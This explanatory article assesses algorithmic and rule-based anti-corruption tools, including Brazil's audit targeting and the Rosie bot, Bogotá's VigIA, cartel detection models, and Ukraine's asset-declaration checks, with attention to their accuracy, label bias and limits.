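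Equal audit rates are only one idea of fairness. If one party's mayors are more corrupt, this rule makes its corrupt mayors more likely to escape audit than corrupt mayors from a cleaner party. But the rule is easy to explain and anyone can check it, which may matter more for a programme that needs support from every party.

Targeting would also change the behaviour the model is meant to predict. After the first round, mayors would have a reason to move suspicious spending into budget items that the model doesn't use. Ash and colleagues therefore recommend keeping some random audits, which would give every mayor some reason to worry and supply new, unbiased labels for retraining the model. If the CGU dropped the lottery completely, it would gradually lose the kind of data used to build the model.

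### Predicting overruns and delays

Few countries audit towns by lottery. Bogotá's oversight office, the Veeduría Distrital, took a cheaper approach with VigIA, which predicts whether a contract will go over budget or finish late. The city's purchasing platform records these outcomes for every contract, so the labels don't depend on what investigators chose to examine. The office has about 0.1% of the city's budget and must monitor hundreds of thousands of contracts a year, so it needs help choosing which ones to examine.

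Salazar and colleagues trained the models on about 87,000 contracts, of which 34% had an overrun or a delay. They used few variables so that inspectors could understand the results, and seven were enough to predict overruns with an AUC of 0.94. Warning signs included a contract signed 20 days or more after its official start date and a supplier that had registered on the platform only recently. Risk began to rise at a contract value of about 24 million pesos, a little above the median, so inspectors who concentrate on the biggest contracts will miss many overruns.

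The overrun model's high score depends on information that comes too late to prevent an overrun. Its variables included the planned length of the contract and the actual length of the work. The model for delays also used both, and comparing them is almost enough to tell whether the work was late. When the researchers limited the overrun model to what an inspector would know before work began, its accuracy fell from 87% to 76%.

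Even 76% needs adjusting, because the researchers balanced their data so that half the contracts had overruns. The real share was below about 18%, since delays were more common than overruns and few contracts had both. At a base rate of 18%, the early model's precision would be about 41%, still more than twice the precision of choosing contracts at random.

A bigger problem is that overruns and delays may have little to do with corruption. The Italian roadworks study found almost no correlation between them and police interest in the winning firm. Salazar and colleagues accept that their models mainly detect "passive waste", which comes from poor skills or incentives, rather than "active waste", from which an official benefits. They regard this as a strength, and cite a study of Italian state agencies in which 83% of waste was passive. But it leaves a large gap in detecting corruption, because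 an official who agrees an inflated price at the start doesn't need an overrun, and the contract may finish on time and on budget.

VigIA covers this gap with a separate index of 11 hand-written red flags, including direct awards, single bidders and suppliers that sell many unrelated things. Contracts signed in 2020 typically triggered three or four flags. VigIA's machine learning predicts inefficiency, while its warnings about possible corruption come from these fixed rules.

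### Learning from proven cartels

A court judgment is stronger evidence than an expert's suspicion or a late delivery, but judgments are rare, and many studies of bid rigging have tested their methods on a single case. *Public procurement cartels* (Fazekas, Tóth and colleagues, 2025) covers 73 proven cartels from Bulgaria, France, Hungary, Latvia, Portugal, Spain and Sweden. Its model is meant to find colluding firms rather than corrupt officials, but the study is a good test of whether patterns learned from known cases help to find new ones.

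The researchers labelled every contract convicted firms won during the cartel as collusive, and every contract the same firms won afterwards as clean. This gave them 6,548 collusive contracts and 9,068 clean ones. Comparing firms with themselves prevents the model from just learning which kinds of company join cartels. The labels are still rough, because a cartel member can win some contracts honestly, and a cartel may continue after its members are convicted.

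The model used information that most countries publish, such as the number of bids and how many different buyers a firm supplies. It could not use price screens that need the losing bids, because most of the countries did not publish those bids. A model trained and tested on a single cartel was up to 97% accurate. Accuracy across all 73 cartels was lower and depended heavily on what was in the training data. The figures below are for a random forest.

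| Contracts in the test | Accuracy | AUC | Clean contracts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| From cartels in the training data | 84% | 0.90 | 12% |
| From new cartels | 72% | 0.66 | 43% |
| From new countries | 69% | 0.58 | 20% |

A model that always guessed "clean" would be right for 58% of the labelled contracts. The 97% figure measures how well a model can recognise more contracts from a cartel that investigators already know about. That can help them build a case, but an authority looking for unknown cartels should expect a result closer to the one in the second row.

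Differences between cartels explain much of the drop. Some cartels tell their members not to bid, which leaves few offers, while others have members submit fake bids, which produces many. In the combined data, the predicted risk was high when there were either very few or very many bids. A model trained only on a cartel with fake bids would learn that many bids are suspicious, and would then miss a cartel whose members hold back from bidding.

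Timing may also have raised the model's accuracy. In the main tests, each cartel's clean contracts all came from later years than its collusive ones, so a general change in purchasing could look like the end of a cartel. The researchers checked this by adding contracts from before the cartels began. Accuracy fell slightly in the first two tests but rose from 69% to 75% in the test on new countries, so timing is probably not the main reason for the model's accuracy.

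Fazekas and colleagues then applied the model to 3.3 million contracts and concluded that potentially collusive firms had won about a third of them. That estimate is hard to trust because a model tends to reproduce the proportions in its training data. The average predicted risk was 44%, close to the 42% share of collusive contracts in the labelled data. The researchers had assembled those data from convicted firms, so the 42% share is a poor guide to the whole market. The scores are more useful for ranking, for example to find markets where both spending and predicted risk are high.

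The researchers acknowledge that the known cartels may be a biased sample, since the most sophisticated ones may never have reached court. They recommend that authorities keep adding the results of new investigations to the model. But if the model decides which markets to investigate, the new labels will have the same bias as those from the two invented towns, unless the authorities also investigate some markets at random.

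### Looking for shell companies in street images

Some warning signs do not appear in purchasing records. A shell company may have a tax number and a bank account but no premises, staff or equipment. Iris, a tool in Rio de Janeiro, uses street images to assess whether a bidder might be such a company. If a firm bidding to supply hospital beds is registered at a small house, an inspector may want to visit.

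Ferreira (2018), in *Reconhecimento de Cenários baseado nas Localizações de Fornecedores do Governo Federal*, tested the same idea at the CGU. Ferreira downloaded Google Street View images of the registered addresses of 30,188 firms that had won federal tenders, four per firm, facing north, south, east and west. Ferreira then took a neural network already trained on 1.8 million photographs to recognise places, and trained it to distinguish shops from other buildings. It did this very well, with an AUC of 0.97.

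Ferreira next checked whether the images helped predict which suppliers the government had suspended as a punishment. The model's other predictors included having few employees, sharing an address with another supplier, and having an owner connected to a blacklisted firm. Suppliers at addresses that looked like shops were slightly less likely to have been suspended, but removing the images from the model did not make its predictions worse.

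This could mean that a building's appearance is weak evidence about the firm inside. Many honest electricians and consultants work from home, and Ferreira notes that some images were out of date or showed the wrong place. But the labels may also be inaccurate. The government can suspend a supplier for reasons unrelated to being a shell company, and a shell company that escaped punishment counts as clean in these data. A fairer test would be to visit a random sample of the addresses and record which firms operate there.

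## Checking officials' asset declarations

An asset declaration is an official's sworn statement of property, income and interests. Checking declarations is a way to look for bribes that leave no trace in a contract but may show up in what the official buys. These checks make little use of machine learning. Ukraine's system, which the IMF's *Ukraine* (2026) ranks among the largest and most advanced in the world, compares declarations with government registers and scores them by fixed rules.

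### Calculating unexplained wealth

The main test is simple arithmetic. If an official's household gained more wealth in a year than its lawful income could pay for, the rest of the money came from somewhere else:

unexplained sum = (closing assets − opening assets) + spending − lawful income

Assets are counted net of debts and valued at what the household paid for them, so that a rise in house prices does not look like hidden income.

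Take an invented official, the deputy head of a regional land office, with these assets in euros:

| | Start of year | End of year |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Savings | 20,000 | 15,000 |
| Car | 0 | 30,000 |
| Land | 0 | 45,000 |
| Loan | 0 | −10,000 |
| Net assets | 100,000 | 160,000 |

The household earned 36,000 euros after tax and spent 18,000 on living costs. The unexplained sum is 60,000 + 18,000 − 36,000, or 42,000 euros. Living costs are the hardest figure to establish, but even without them, 24,000 euros would be unexplained. The official may have a good explanation, such as an inheritance or the sale of something that an earlier declaration left out.

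The National Agency on Corruption Prevention (NACP), which runs Ukraine's system, applied this test to a former logistics official in the National Guard. According to NACP's *Full verification of declarations* (2026), between 2021 and 2024 the official and a son acquired property, a vehicle and cryptocurrency worth 4.3 million hryvnias more than their lawful income.

The result is only as good as the entries, and a dishonest official can change it in several ways:

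| What the deputy head does | Effect on the entries | Unexplained sum |
|---|---|---|
| Declares everything truthfully | None | 42,000 |
| Records the car at 5,000 | Closing assets fall by 25,000 | 17,000 |
| Puts the land in a parent's name | Closing assets fall by 45,000 | −3,000 |
| Claimed 42,000 of imaginary cash a year earlier | Opening assets rise by 42,000 | 0 |

The last method is to declare too much. Cash that an official falsely claims to hold this year can appear to explain the purchase of a house next year. NACP's findings for 2025 include a former Supreme Court judge who allegedly overstated bank balances by 4.9 million hryvnias. They also include a former deputy head of a regional office of the State Audit Service, the body that runs Ukraine's procurement indicators, who could not show that 8 million hryvnias in declared cash existed. NACP did not say why either of them might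 have overstated their assets.

### How Ukraine processes a declaration

Ukrainian officials filed over 634,000 declarations for 2025, as reported in NACP's *Cash in 90 currencies of the world, real estate abroad* (2026). Each one can go through up to four stages:

1. **Filling in the form.** The official can request a report of what state registers hold about the household and copy it into the draft automatically.
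2. **Risk rating.** Software looks for inconsistencies within the declaration and between the declaration and the registers, then gives it a risk score. NACP calls this "logical and arithmetic control".
3. **Automated check.** Declarations with a low score can go through a second comparison with registers and earlier declarations. The official receives a certificate if the software finds no discrepancy above 150 subsistence minimums, a legal unit based on basic living costs. It must also find no sign of a conflict of interest, unexplained wealth or wrongly valued property.
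4. **Full verification.** NACP staff examine the declarations with the highest scores, a process that can take up to 120 days. They check the accuracy of the entries and the value of the assets, and look for conflicts of interest and unexplained wealth.

Transparency International Ukraine (TI Ukraine) describes the risk rating as a set of rules and coefficients, and NACP refers to formulas. Neither mentions a model that learns from past cases. NACP keeps the rules secret, so outsiders cannot check whether the rating uses one.

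According to NACP (2026), 607,708 of the declarations for 2025 were eligible for the automated check, and 244,659 (40.26%) passed. The pass rate was between 24% and 28% for the 2021 to 2023 declarations and rose to 40% for 2024. NACP suggests that officials now fill in the form more accurately, helped by the automatic copying.

TI Ukraine sees the copying as a flaw. If an official copies an entry from a register and the software checks it against the same register, the two will match even if the register is wrong. The pass rate may therefore have risen because officials type less, even if they are no more honest than before.

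A failed check is also hard to interpret. NACP says that a declaration can fail because it contains information that no register can confirm, and that failing does not mean the official lied. This can penalise candour, because an official who declares a flat abroad may fail when the software cannot verify it, and could have avoided that failure by leaving the flat out.

### How successful are the full verifications?

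NACP completed 354 full verifications in the first five months of 2026. NACP's *Full verification of declarations* (2026) lists the results:

| Finding | Declarations | Share of 354 |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation | 351 | 99% |
| Signs of false information | 213 | 60% |
| Signs of illicit enrichment | 6 | 2% |
| Signs of unjustified assets | 5 | 1% |

The 99% figure is a poor measure of the risk rating. If almost every declaration contains some mistake, NACP could choose files at random and get nearly the same result. The second row is more useful because it covers false information serious enough for a criminal case or an administrative fine.

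The last two rows are closest to the wealth calculation. Illicit enrichment is a crime, while "unjustified assets" are assets that prosecutors can ask a civil court to confiscate. Both are rare among the results, so the system mostly catches officials for what they wrote in their declarations or left out. That may be a practical way to reach corrupt officials, since proving that someone owned an undeclared house is easier than proving where the money came from.

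NACP itself gives a success rate of 63%. It does not show the calculation, but the last three rows add up to 224 declarations, which is 63% of 354. The same method reproduces its 61% rate for the first seven months of the year. If NACP did add the categories, it counted some declarations twice. The National Guard official's declaration, for example, showed signs of both false information and unjustified assets. Alternatively, NACP may have left some checks out of the total, since it refers to verifications "with approved results".

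About 60% of the declarations that staff examined showed signs of a punishable offence. In 2021 the figure was 27% (282 of 1,043), and NACP (2026) credits the improvement to selecting declarations by risk. But the kind of official under examination also changed, which makes the two figures harder to compare. According to Kyiv Independent's *The main problem with Ukraine's corruption prevention watchdog* (2026), NACP used to start with top officials and work down, until a 2023 law made risk the criterion instead of rank. In 2025, 164 of the declarations with violations came from members of local councils. Local councillors may lie more often than ministers, or their lies may be easier to detect.

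It is also unclear how much better the rating is than chance, because nobody knows what share of all declarations contain false information. A 60% success rate would be impressive if that share were 5%, but not if it were 50%. NACP could estimate the share by fully verifying a few hundred declarations chosen at random.

The 1.66 billion hryvnias of false information that NACP reported for early 2026 is the total value of the misstatements, not an estimate of bribes or of money the state could recover. The misstatements can include cash that officials claimed to have but could not prove they had.

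### What the registers cannot see

Registers work well for domestic land, company shares and cars in an official's own name. NACP acknowledges that its risk rating cannot detect property an official uses if the right to that property is unregistered or missing from the registers.

Ukrainian officials and their families declared cash in almost 90 currencies for 2025, but no register can confirm that any of it exists. Staff who check the declarations can only assess whether the household earned enough in the past to have saved that much. A member of the Zakarpattia Regional Council could not satisfy them about where savings of 83.8 million hryvnias came from.

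Cryptocurrency raises the same problem. Officials reported almost 839 million hryvnias' worth at the end of 2025. How much they left out is unknown, but one case suggests the amounts can be large. NACP found signs that a deputy director at the state rocket manufacturer Yuzhmash had submitted a declaration with false information totaling 229.4 million hryvnias. The deputy director had allegedly concealed cryptocurrency and could not substantiate transfers to other people for investment in it.

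Officials and their families also declared 3,904 properties outside Ukraine, most often in Germany, Poland and Spain. Full verification found undeclared ones too, including a former ambassador-at-large's apartment in Spain worth 11.1 million hryvnias. Foreign bank accounts are even harder to find. In one case, a regional pension official allegedly gave more than $500,000 to a spouse, who kept it in Austrian accounts.

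The IMF recommended that Ukraine change its laws to give NACP access to foreign financial information. TI Ukraine argues that the agency could do more with its existing tools, for example by sending more requests abroad and using a regional agreement for exchanging data on declarations. These steps would help staff with individual cases, but they would not help the automated check unless the data arrived in bulk, in a form that software could match to named officials.

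Assets in other people's names are probably the hardest to catch automatically, because the register correctly lists someone else as the owner. NACP alleges that the acting head of a police station in Poltava region acquired two vehicles and rights to two apartments, worth about 14 million hryvnias, in the names of his mother and stepfather. Software can flag a pensioner who buys a vehicle worth several years' income, but only if its data show that the pensioner is an official's parent. There is even less data to link an official to a friend. The police officer also allegedly failed to declare a partner he lived with, and the partner's four apartments and 23.5 million hryvnias in cash.

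For such cases, Ukraine also has lifestyle monitoring, in which NACP staff compare how an official lives with what the official can afford. It found signs of over 366 million hryvnias in unjustified assets and illicit enrichment in the first half of 2026, while full verifications found about 114 million in seven months. The totals may overlap, but they suggest that starting from a visible house or car is a better way to find unexplained wealth than starting from the declaration form. But TI Ukraine points out that lifestyle monitoring has no time limit, so NACP can watch a family's private life for more than a year.

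If declarations are public, journalists and neighbours can also notice when an official's house is missing from them. OECD's *Fostering a Culture of Integrity in Ukraine* says public access has helped civil society detect unexplained wealth, though European courts have limited what governments may publish.

### The minister who passed

The dispute over the automated check intensified after the case of Herman Halushchenko, a former energy and justice minister whose declarations for 2021 and 2024 both passed. In February 2026 prosecutors charged him with money laundering and organised crime in a case about corruption at the state nuclear company, Energoatom. NACP began a full verification only in March. TI Ukraine names other officials whose declarations passed and who later became suspects, including a former deputy director of the State Bureau of Investigations and a former deputy environment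 minister.

Viktor Pavlushchyk, the head of NACP, does not consider this a failure. He told the *Kyiv Independent* that an automated check only compares a declaration with the data the state has, and that the state has no data on overseas accounts or cash. He is right that nobody should expect the software to find those assets if an official hides them.

But this reply makes the consequences of passing harder to defend. NACP's procedure prioritised senior officials for full verification unless their declarations had already passed the automated check. TI Ukraine says this exemption applied even to declarations with a high risk rating. A minister who kept all their assets abroad or in cash could therefore pass because the registers had no record of them, and then lose priority for the human check that might have found them. NACP says a declaration that passes can still be fully verified if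 there are legal grounds, and it eventually opened a full verification of Halushchenko. By then, anti-corruption detectives had already done the work that the check was supposed to prompt.

These cases show that the automated check can miss serious suspects, but nobody will know how often unless NACP also fully verifies a random sample of the declarations that passed.

TI Ukraine also argues that the automated check has no basis in law. Parliament provided for full verification, and NACP added the automated version to its own procedure in December 2023. NACP replied that the two are separate instruments and that TI Ukraine misinterprets them. The exemption from full verification matters more than what the check is called. If passing the automated check did not affect who faced full verification, the check would just be a service to help officials correct their forms, which is how NACP describes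 it.

### Secret rules

NACP last published the rules behind its risk rating in 2020. According to TI Ukraine, it now withholds them even from its own public council, and international auditors found no legal grounds for the secrecy.

As with procurement red flags, the argument for keeping the rules secret is that officials who know them can stay just inside them. That argument seems weaker here, because the most effective ways to evade the checks are to use cash, foreign accounts and relatives, and NACP has publicly explained that its software cannot detect some of these. Secrecy protects the exact thresholds and weights, which matter mainly to officials with smaller discrepancies. As in procurement, it also prevents outsiders from checking that the rules are even-handed.

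NACP's *IMF experts have set out recommendations for further improving the declaration* (2026) summarises a compromise suggested by the IMF, in which independent experts would examine the settings under a confidentiality agreement and recommend improvements. This would let outsiders look for errors without showing officials how to evade the checks, although the public would have to trust the experts' account.

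### Who gets a full verification, and what follows

NACP completed 970 full verifications in 2025, and TI Ukraine complains that most target lower-level officials. By spring 2026, NACP under Pavlushchyk had completed full verifications of only two ministers. Pavlushchyk answered that if the agency checked only the people the public cares about, the other 699,000 officials would never be checked. But at the 2025 rate, checking 699,000 people once would take about 720 years. Nearly all of them will never be fully verified under any policy, so NACP has to choose how to use roughly a thousand checks a year. Some should go to junior officials, or they would have nothing to fear. But a minister can do more damage than a village councillor, and a risk score based on discrepancies in a form does not measure how much damage an official could do.

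The secrecy around one check of a very senior official added to the critics' distrust. In early 2025 NACP fully verified the declaration of Andriy Yermak, then the president's chief of staff, and found only minor inaccuracies. The check became public in January 2026, after Yermak had resigned. NACP said it had withheld the information for security reasons, at the request of a law enforcement agency. The check may have been sound, but outsiders could not assess it at the time. Transparency International Ukraine adds that no special safeguards apply when NACP verifies its own leaders' declarations. In mid-2026 the organization reported that a mandatory external audit of NACP was still blocked.

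Pressure from lenders has had some effect. According to the Centre of Policy and Legal Reform, Ukraine's updated memorandum with the IMF included twice-yearly public reports on results and new rules to strengthen the verification of high-level officials. A revised procedure for selecting declarations took effect on 2 October 2026, according to ЮРЛІГА's *З 2 жовтня діє оновлений порядок відбору декларацій для повної перевірки* (2026). NACP announced that it was prioritizing top officials and high-risk areas.

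TI Ukraine's last major complaint is that few cases reach court. According to figures it cites from the data service Opendatabot, investigators opened 358 criminal cases for false declarations in 2024 and sent 20 (6%) to court. In 2025, they opened 258 and sent 17 (7%). The eventual rates are probably higher, because a case opened in November is unlikely to reach court by December. The number of cases waiting in court has also grown, from 38 in January 2026 to 70 by the end of July.

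Few cases have been completed. Between 2024 and July 2026, full verifications led to 17 final convictions, and five other defendants escaped liability because the time limit had expired. The penalties are often small. A court fined a member of Dubno City Council 69,700 hryvnias for a false declaration that involved over 7.5 million hryvnias in cash, so the fine was less than 1% of the cash. The court also banned the councillor from certain posts for a year. An official who weighed such a fine against the chance of a full verification would have little reason to be honest, unless losing the post mattered more than the money.

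### Checking for conflicts of interest before a contract

Other European countries also use rules to sort declarations. Guidelines from Greece's National Transparency Authority place a "numerical/logical control" before the more detailed check and include draft risk criteria. *Asset and Interest Disclosure Systems in EU Member and Candidate States* (Di Nicola, Baratto and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard framework for risk analysis across the EU and a roadmap for automating these systems.

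Romania's PREVENT system uses fixed rules for a narrower purpose, finding conflicts of interest in public tenders. The country's National Integrity Agency has run it since 2017. Buyers enter the names of the officials responsible for a tender, and the software checks whether they have family or business ties to the owners and managers of the bidding firms. If it finds a tie, the agency warns the buyer, who can replace the official or exclude the bidder before signing the contract.

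Detecting conflicts of interest is easier than detecting unexplained wealth. The software only has to establish that two people are related or do business together, which civil and company registers often record, not trace where money came from. The remedy is also simpler, since replacing a member of an evaluation committee does not require a court case. But PREVENT depends on registers too, and it will miss a conflict if the official's partner in the winning firm is an old friend and no record links the two.

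## Auditing legislators' expense claims

Legislators' expense claims are easier to check than asset declarations, because each claim has a date, a supplier and usually a receipt. Members of Brazil's lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, can reclaim the cost of meals, fuel, flights, car hire and other work expenses up to a monthly allowance. In 2021 the allowance was between 30,788 and 45,612 reais, depending on the member's state (Odilla and Veloso, 2024, *Citizens and Their Bots That Sniff Corruption*). The Chamber publishes the claims online.

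In 2016 three Brazilians who worked in technology set out to audit legislators' expense claims with software. They named their project Operação Serenata de Amor after a Brazilian chocolate, alluding to a Swedish scandal over a politician's purchases, which included Toblerone. Odilla and Mattoni report in *Unveiling the layers of data activism* that 1,286 people donated 80,424 reais (about $24,700), enough to pay a team of eight for three months.

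The Serenata de Amor team built Rosie, a program that flags suspicious claims, and Jarbas, a public website where people could look up a flagged claim and see the receipt if the Chamber had scanned it. The process was never fully automatic. Someone ran Rosie by hand about once a month, according to the project's guide.

### Rosie's six checks

The project described Rosie as artificial intelligence, but most of its checks are plain rules. Documentation of the code on Mintlify, a site that hosts software guides, lists six:

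| Check | Rosie flags a claim if | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Meal price | The meal cost far more than others at the same or similar restaurants | Statistical |
| Travel | The distance between a member's meals that day was unusual, or there were more than eight | Statistical, plus a fixed limit |
| Closed company | The supplier was already deregistered, suspended or otherwise irregular | Rule |
| Monthly limit | The claim takes the member over the limit for that type of expense | Rule |
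| Election candidate | The supplier is registered as a candidate for office | Rule |
| Tax number | The supplier's tax number is invalid | Rule |

The Chamber pays only for a member's own meals, so a very large bill may mean that the member also paid for guests. The source code, available on Code Climate, sets a separate threshold for each restaurant where more than three members have made more than 20 claims in total:

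threshold = mean claim + 3 × standard deviation

If claims at a hypothetical restaurant average 60 reais with a standard deviation of 25, the threshold is 135 reais, and Rosie flags a claim for 150. A restaurant with only a few claims has no reliable average, so Rosie uses k-means clustering to sort the restaurants with more claims into three groups with similar prices, then matches the restaurant to the closest group. The threshold is then the group's average plus four standard deviations. The code skips suppliers with "hotel" in their name, because the bill might include a room.

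Inflated claims can keep each other from being flagged, because they raise the mean and the standard deviation. Suppose a restaurant has 40 claims, 38 for 50 reais and two for 500. The threshold is 367 reais, and Rosie flags both large claims. If five of the 40 claims are for 500 reais, the threshold rises to 553 and Rosie flags none of them. The method described earlier for Ukrainian food prices is less vulnerable to this because it uses medians.

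The travel check adds up the distances between all the places where a member claimed for meals on one day. It compares the total with the distance a fitted curve predicts for that number of meals, and flags roughly the most unusual 0.1% of days. An overview on Mintlify describes this as detecting physically impossible speeds, but the code doesn't calculate speeds, and it uses only the date of each claim, not the time. A member could have lunch in Brasília and fly to São Paulo for dinner. The check would flag about one day in a thousand even if every member were honest.

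The fixed limit of eight meals a day is cruder but easier to defend. In 2016 one member repaid 727 reais that he had claimed for 13 meals in one day. The meals averaged 56 reais each, so a check on prices alone could easily have missed them.

The rules are also easy to explain, but they depend on someone keeping the lists up to date. The closed-company check compares the date a company's status changed with the date of the expense, so it does not flag a restaurant that closed after the meal. The code loads a company file dated 3 September 2016. If nobody replaced that file, Rosie would have missed every company that closed later.

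The team also typed the monthly limits into the code. The limit for fuel was 6,000 reais from September 2015. If a member claims 2,500, 2,500 and 1,500 reais for fuel in one month, the third claim takes the total to 6,500 and Rosie flags it. This check would not flag a member who claimed 5,900 reais every month for fuel that nobody bought.

The tax-number check uses the last two digits of a Brazilian tax number, which are calculated from the other digits. Invented numbers usually fail the check, but so do genuine numbers with a typing error.

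None of the six checks covers the individual items on a receipt. The Chamber does not reimburse alcohol, so a person has to open the receipt to see whether a lunch included wine.

### Why the Senate was harder to check

The developers could program only rules that the legislature had written. The Chamber's regulations exclude alcohol and other people's meals, and set monthly limits for several types of expense. The Senate's rules were less clear, so the developers concentrated on the Chamber.

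The Senate's data were also less detailed and did not record what type of document supported each claim. The project extended Rosie to the Senate, but only the tax-number check runs on senators' claims. This check can show that a supplier's number is invalid, but not that the expense broke a rule.

Legislatures usually write their own expense rules, so this gives legislators a reason to keep them vague. Even when the rules are clear, software can show that a member spent too much on taxis but cannot determine whether a permitted journey had any public purpose.

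### 587 requests and 62 answers

In January 2017 the project's supporters spent five days reviewing Rosie's alerts one by one. They sent the Chamber 587 requests under Brazil's access-to-information law, questioning 971 reimbursements. Odilla and Veloso report that the supporters received only 62 answers. They had unknowingly overloaded the small department that checked claims by hand. The Chamber started sending standard replies that told them to contact the politicians directly.

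The software made complaints much easier to file, but to answer them, the Chamber's staff still had to examine each claim individually. The project also built a browser extension that opened the Chamber's contact form with a complaint already written. Neto (2022) estimates that the whole process took about ten minutes per complaint.

Only the Chamber can rule on whether a reimbursement was legal, and with so few answers, nobody could work out Rosie's precision. A team member's slides on Speaker Deck list about 3,000 suspicious reimbursements and 629 reports about 216 members of Congress. The volunteers reported the cases they found convincing, so the number of reports doesn't measure how many reimbursements broke the rules. Rights CoLab nevertheless describes Rosie's alerts as thousands of instances of fraud.

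The group next approached the federal audit court and prosecutors. It says it learned that a loss had to exceed 10,000 reais, or 76,000 in some cases, to justify the cost of an official procedure. Most expense claims are far smaller. Rights CoLab counts over 600 reported claims worth $70,000 in total, an average of about $115, or 380 reais at the 2016 exchange rate. It would take about 26 such claims to reach the lower minimum.

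The project complained that members were informally "permitted" to steal smaller amounts. That is slightly overstated, because the Chamber could still demand the money back, but in most of these cases it had not answered. A minimum is reasonable for a single mistake, since an investigation could easily cost more than 380 reais. But a member who wrongly claimed 380 reais every week would take almost 20,000 a year, and would never reach the minimum if officials assessed each claim separately.

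### Naming members on Twitter

The project's code of conduct barred it from publishing politicians' names until the authorities had dealt with its questions. One of the founders broke this rule by creating an automated Twitter account for Rosie, which began posting in May 2017. Each post named a member and their state, linked to the claim on Jarbas and asked followers to help check it. The founder recalled a big argument within the group, which ended when the others saw the account was getting results. Some politicians replied to justify their spending, and some repaid the money.

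Volunteers had checked the claims before complaining to the Chamber. On Twitter, the accusations appeared before anyone had checked them, and followers with no training were expected to do it. If most of Rosie's alerts were false, as in the earlier example of 10,000 contracts, the posts cast suspicion on many honest members.

The approach also put the project's team at risk. They took legal advice to avoid accusations of defamation, and some of the original members kept their passports at hand and memorised escape routes in case of threats.

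The account attracted almost 40,000 followers, but its posts received few likes or comments. At first Rosie tagged the politicians to notify them. Twitter blocked the account under its policy on automated posts, and the developers removed the tags. The developers said this change reduced engagement. Odilla and Mattoni found that politicians became less likely to reply over the years. Some followers were frustrated that the posts kept reporting the same kind of misuse.

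### The decline of Serenata de Amor

The first fundraising campaign succeeded, but the project never found a steady income. In July 2021 it had 155 regular donors, who gave 62% of the 4,500 reais a month it needed for maintenance. One founder had hoped for millions a year, a staff of 100 and "an independent data-driven court of accounts".

The project attracted many volunteers, but most of those who helped stopped after a few days. More than 600 people joined its online discussion group, and 102 contributed on GitHub, a site for sharing code. One founder said that many developers mainly wanted the contribution on their GitHub profile, where employers would see it. Others wanted to do more but did not know Python, the programming language used for Rosie. An early rule that all discussion had to be in English probably also discouraged some Brazilians.

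In February 2018 Open Knowledge Brasil, a charity that campaigns for open data, took over the project. One founder stayed for a year to help with the transition, but by 2020 everyone in the original core group had left, and the charity no longer treated Rosie as a priority. The program ran out of memory and stopped working in March 2021, and finding and fixing the problem took five months. On 10 November 2022 Rosie stopped posting. One follower suspected that Twitter's new charges for automated accounts were the cause. The charity promised to investigate, but the account was still inactive in October 2023.

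The project is now dormant. Sanders and Schneier reported in *Rewiring Democracy* in 2026 that the project's code had not had a substantive update in about six years and that Jarbas was offline. Open Knowledge Brasil had shrunk from 15 staff to eight, all part-time.

The charity's main project is now Querido Diário, which collects the official gazettes of 469 municipalities, home to about a third of Brazilians, in one searchable database. Journalists at The Intercept Brasil used it to show that a flood-protection contractor had hired the chief inspector responsible for assessing its work. Journalists decide what to investigate and publish from the records, and the project makes no automatic accusations.

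### Keeping people in the checking

Operação Política Supervisionada (OPS), another Brazilian project, relied less on automation. It began in 2013, when a salesman posted a video showing how to compare politicians' expenses with the tax authority's company records. Volunteers then visited and photographed suppliers' addresses to check whether the companies were real. The street-image models described earlier are meant to replace this kind of inspection.

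OPS later added a program, RobOps, that collects claims, cross-checks them and emails its findings every day. OPS also has a phone app in which people mark expenses as suspicious or not. But the founder left part of the work to volunteers, who read receipts, request documents and investigate. He told Odilla and Veloso that he wanted citizens to help find irregularities, and that he thought Serenata de Amor's reliance on technology reduced them to spectators.

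People can also combine small claims into a case that an authority will take seriously. When OPS's founder first reported a senator to the federal audit court, a court employee advised him to file several complaints at once, because the court would probably shelve a single one. OPS then reported 20 members of Congress together. The employee also put him in touch with a journalist, and the findings appeared on *Fantástico*, a popular Sunday television show. In April 2021 the show aired a 13-minute report on OPS's investigation of more than 27 million reais in suspicious fuel claims from 2019 and 2020, naming the politicians one by one.

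OPS kept people involved but was still short of money. In the first half of 2021, monthly donations ranged from 534 to about 1,700 reais, and the founder had sold an apartment to show his commitment to the project. OPS depends heavily on him because he hands out the tasks and leads the main investigations. Politicians' formal complaints against him also took up a lot of his time. Still, OPS was active in October 2023, almost a year after Rosie's last post.

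### Repayments and their effect on claims

OPS calculates that politicians have repaid more than 6.22 million reais after its volunteers found irregular spending. That is at most about 3% of what the 513 members of the Chamber could claim in one year under the 2021 allowances, which came to at least 190 million reais. Some of the repayments may have come from politicians outside the Chamber, because OPS also monitors state assemblies and municipalities. OPS's findings also contributed to several convictions, and one politician went to prison.

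Serenata de Amor's repayments are harder to total. Sanders and Schneier say only that naming politicians on social media led to "at least some voluntary return of funds". The project's best-documented success, a repayment for 13 meals, dates from 2016, before Rosie had a Twitter account, so it cannot be evidence that the automated posts worked.

Repayment alone is a weak deterrent, because a member who returns the money only when caught still gains on average from making false claims. Bad publicity also deters false claims, but this effect probably weakened as people stopped paying attention to Rosie's posts.

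These figures do not show whether members started claiming less. Odilla and Veloso relied on interviews, observation and documents, and did not measure changes in spending. A field experiment with another citizen-built Brazilian tool, for monitoring school construction, found no effect, so it would be unwise to assume that Rosie had one. A basic test is possible because the Chamber's published claims go back to 2009. If Rosie deterred abuse, very expensive meals and payments to closed companies should have become rarer after 2016, relative to the trend in types of spending that Rosie did not check. Even then, it would be hard to separate Rosie's effect from that of OPS, which was examining the same members' claims.

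## Monitoring police, judges and legislators at work

A monitoring tool can check expense claims against written limits, but few rules specify how politely a police officer must speak, how long a judge may take over a case, or whether a legislator may look at a phone during a debate. Anyone who builds a tool to monitor such conduct first has to choose a standard, and many disputes about these tools concern that choice.

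### Predicting which officers will cause harm

Many US police departments have an early intervention system, which flags officers who show warning signs so that a supervisor can offer counselling or training. Most of these systems use thresholds, such as three uses of force within 90 days. *Identifying Police Officers at Risk of Adverse Events* (Carton, Helsby and colleagues, 2016) points out that such rules treat an officer on the midnight shift in a high-crime area the same as one who patrols the business district in the morning. Officers can also stay below a threshold by not reporting what they did.

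The researchers built a replacement system for the police department in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, that predicts which officers will have an "adverse event" in the next year, meaning an incident for which internal affairs staff find the officer at fault. These incidents include unjustified force and complaints that investigators uphold, but also preventable car accidents and injuries. The model is a random forest that uses 432 features drawn from records of arrests, traffic stops, emergency calls, training and past complaints. The researchers trained it on earlier years and tested it on later ones. An officer's own history with internal affairs was the best predictor.

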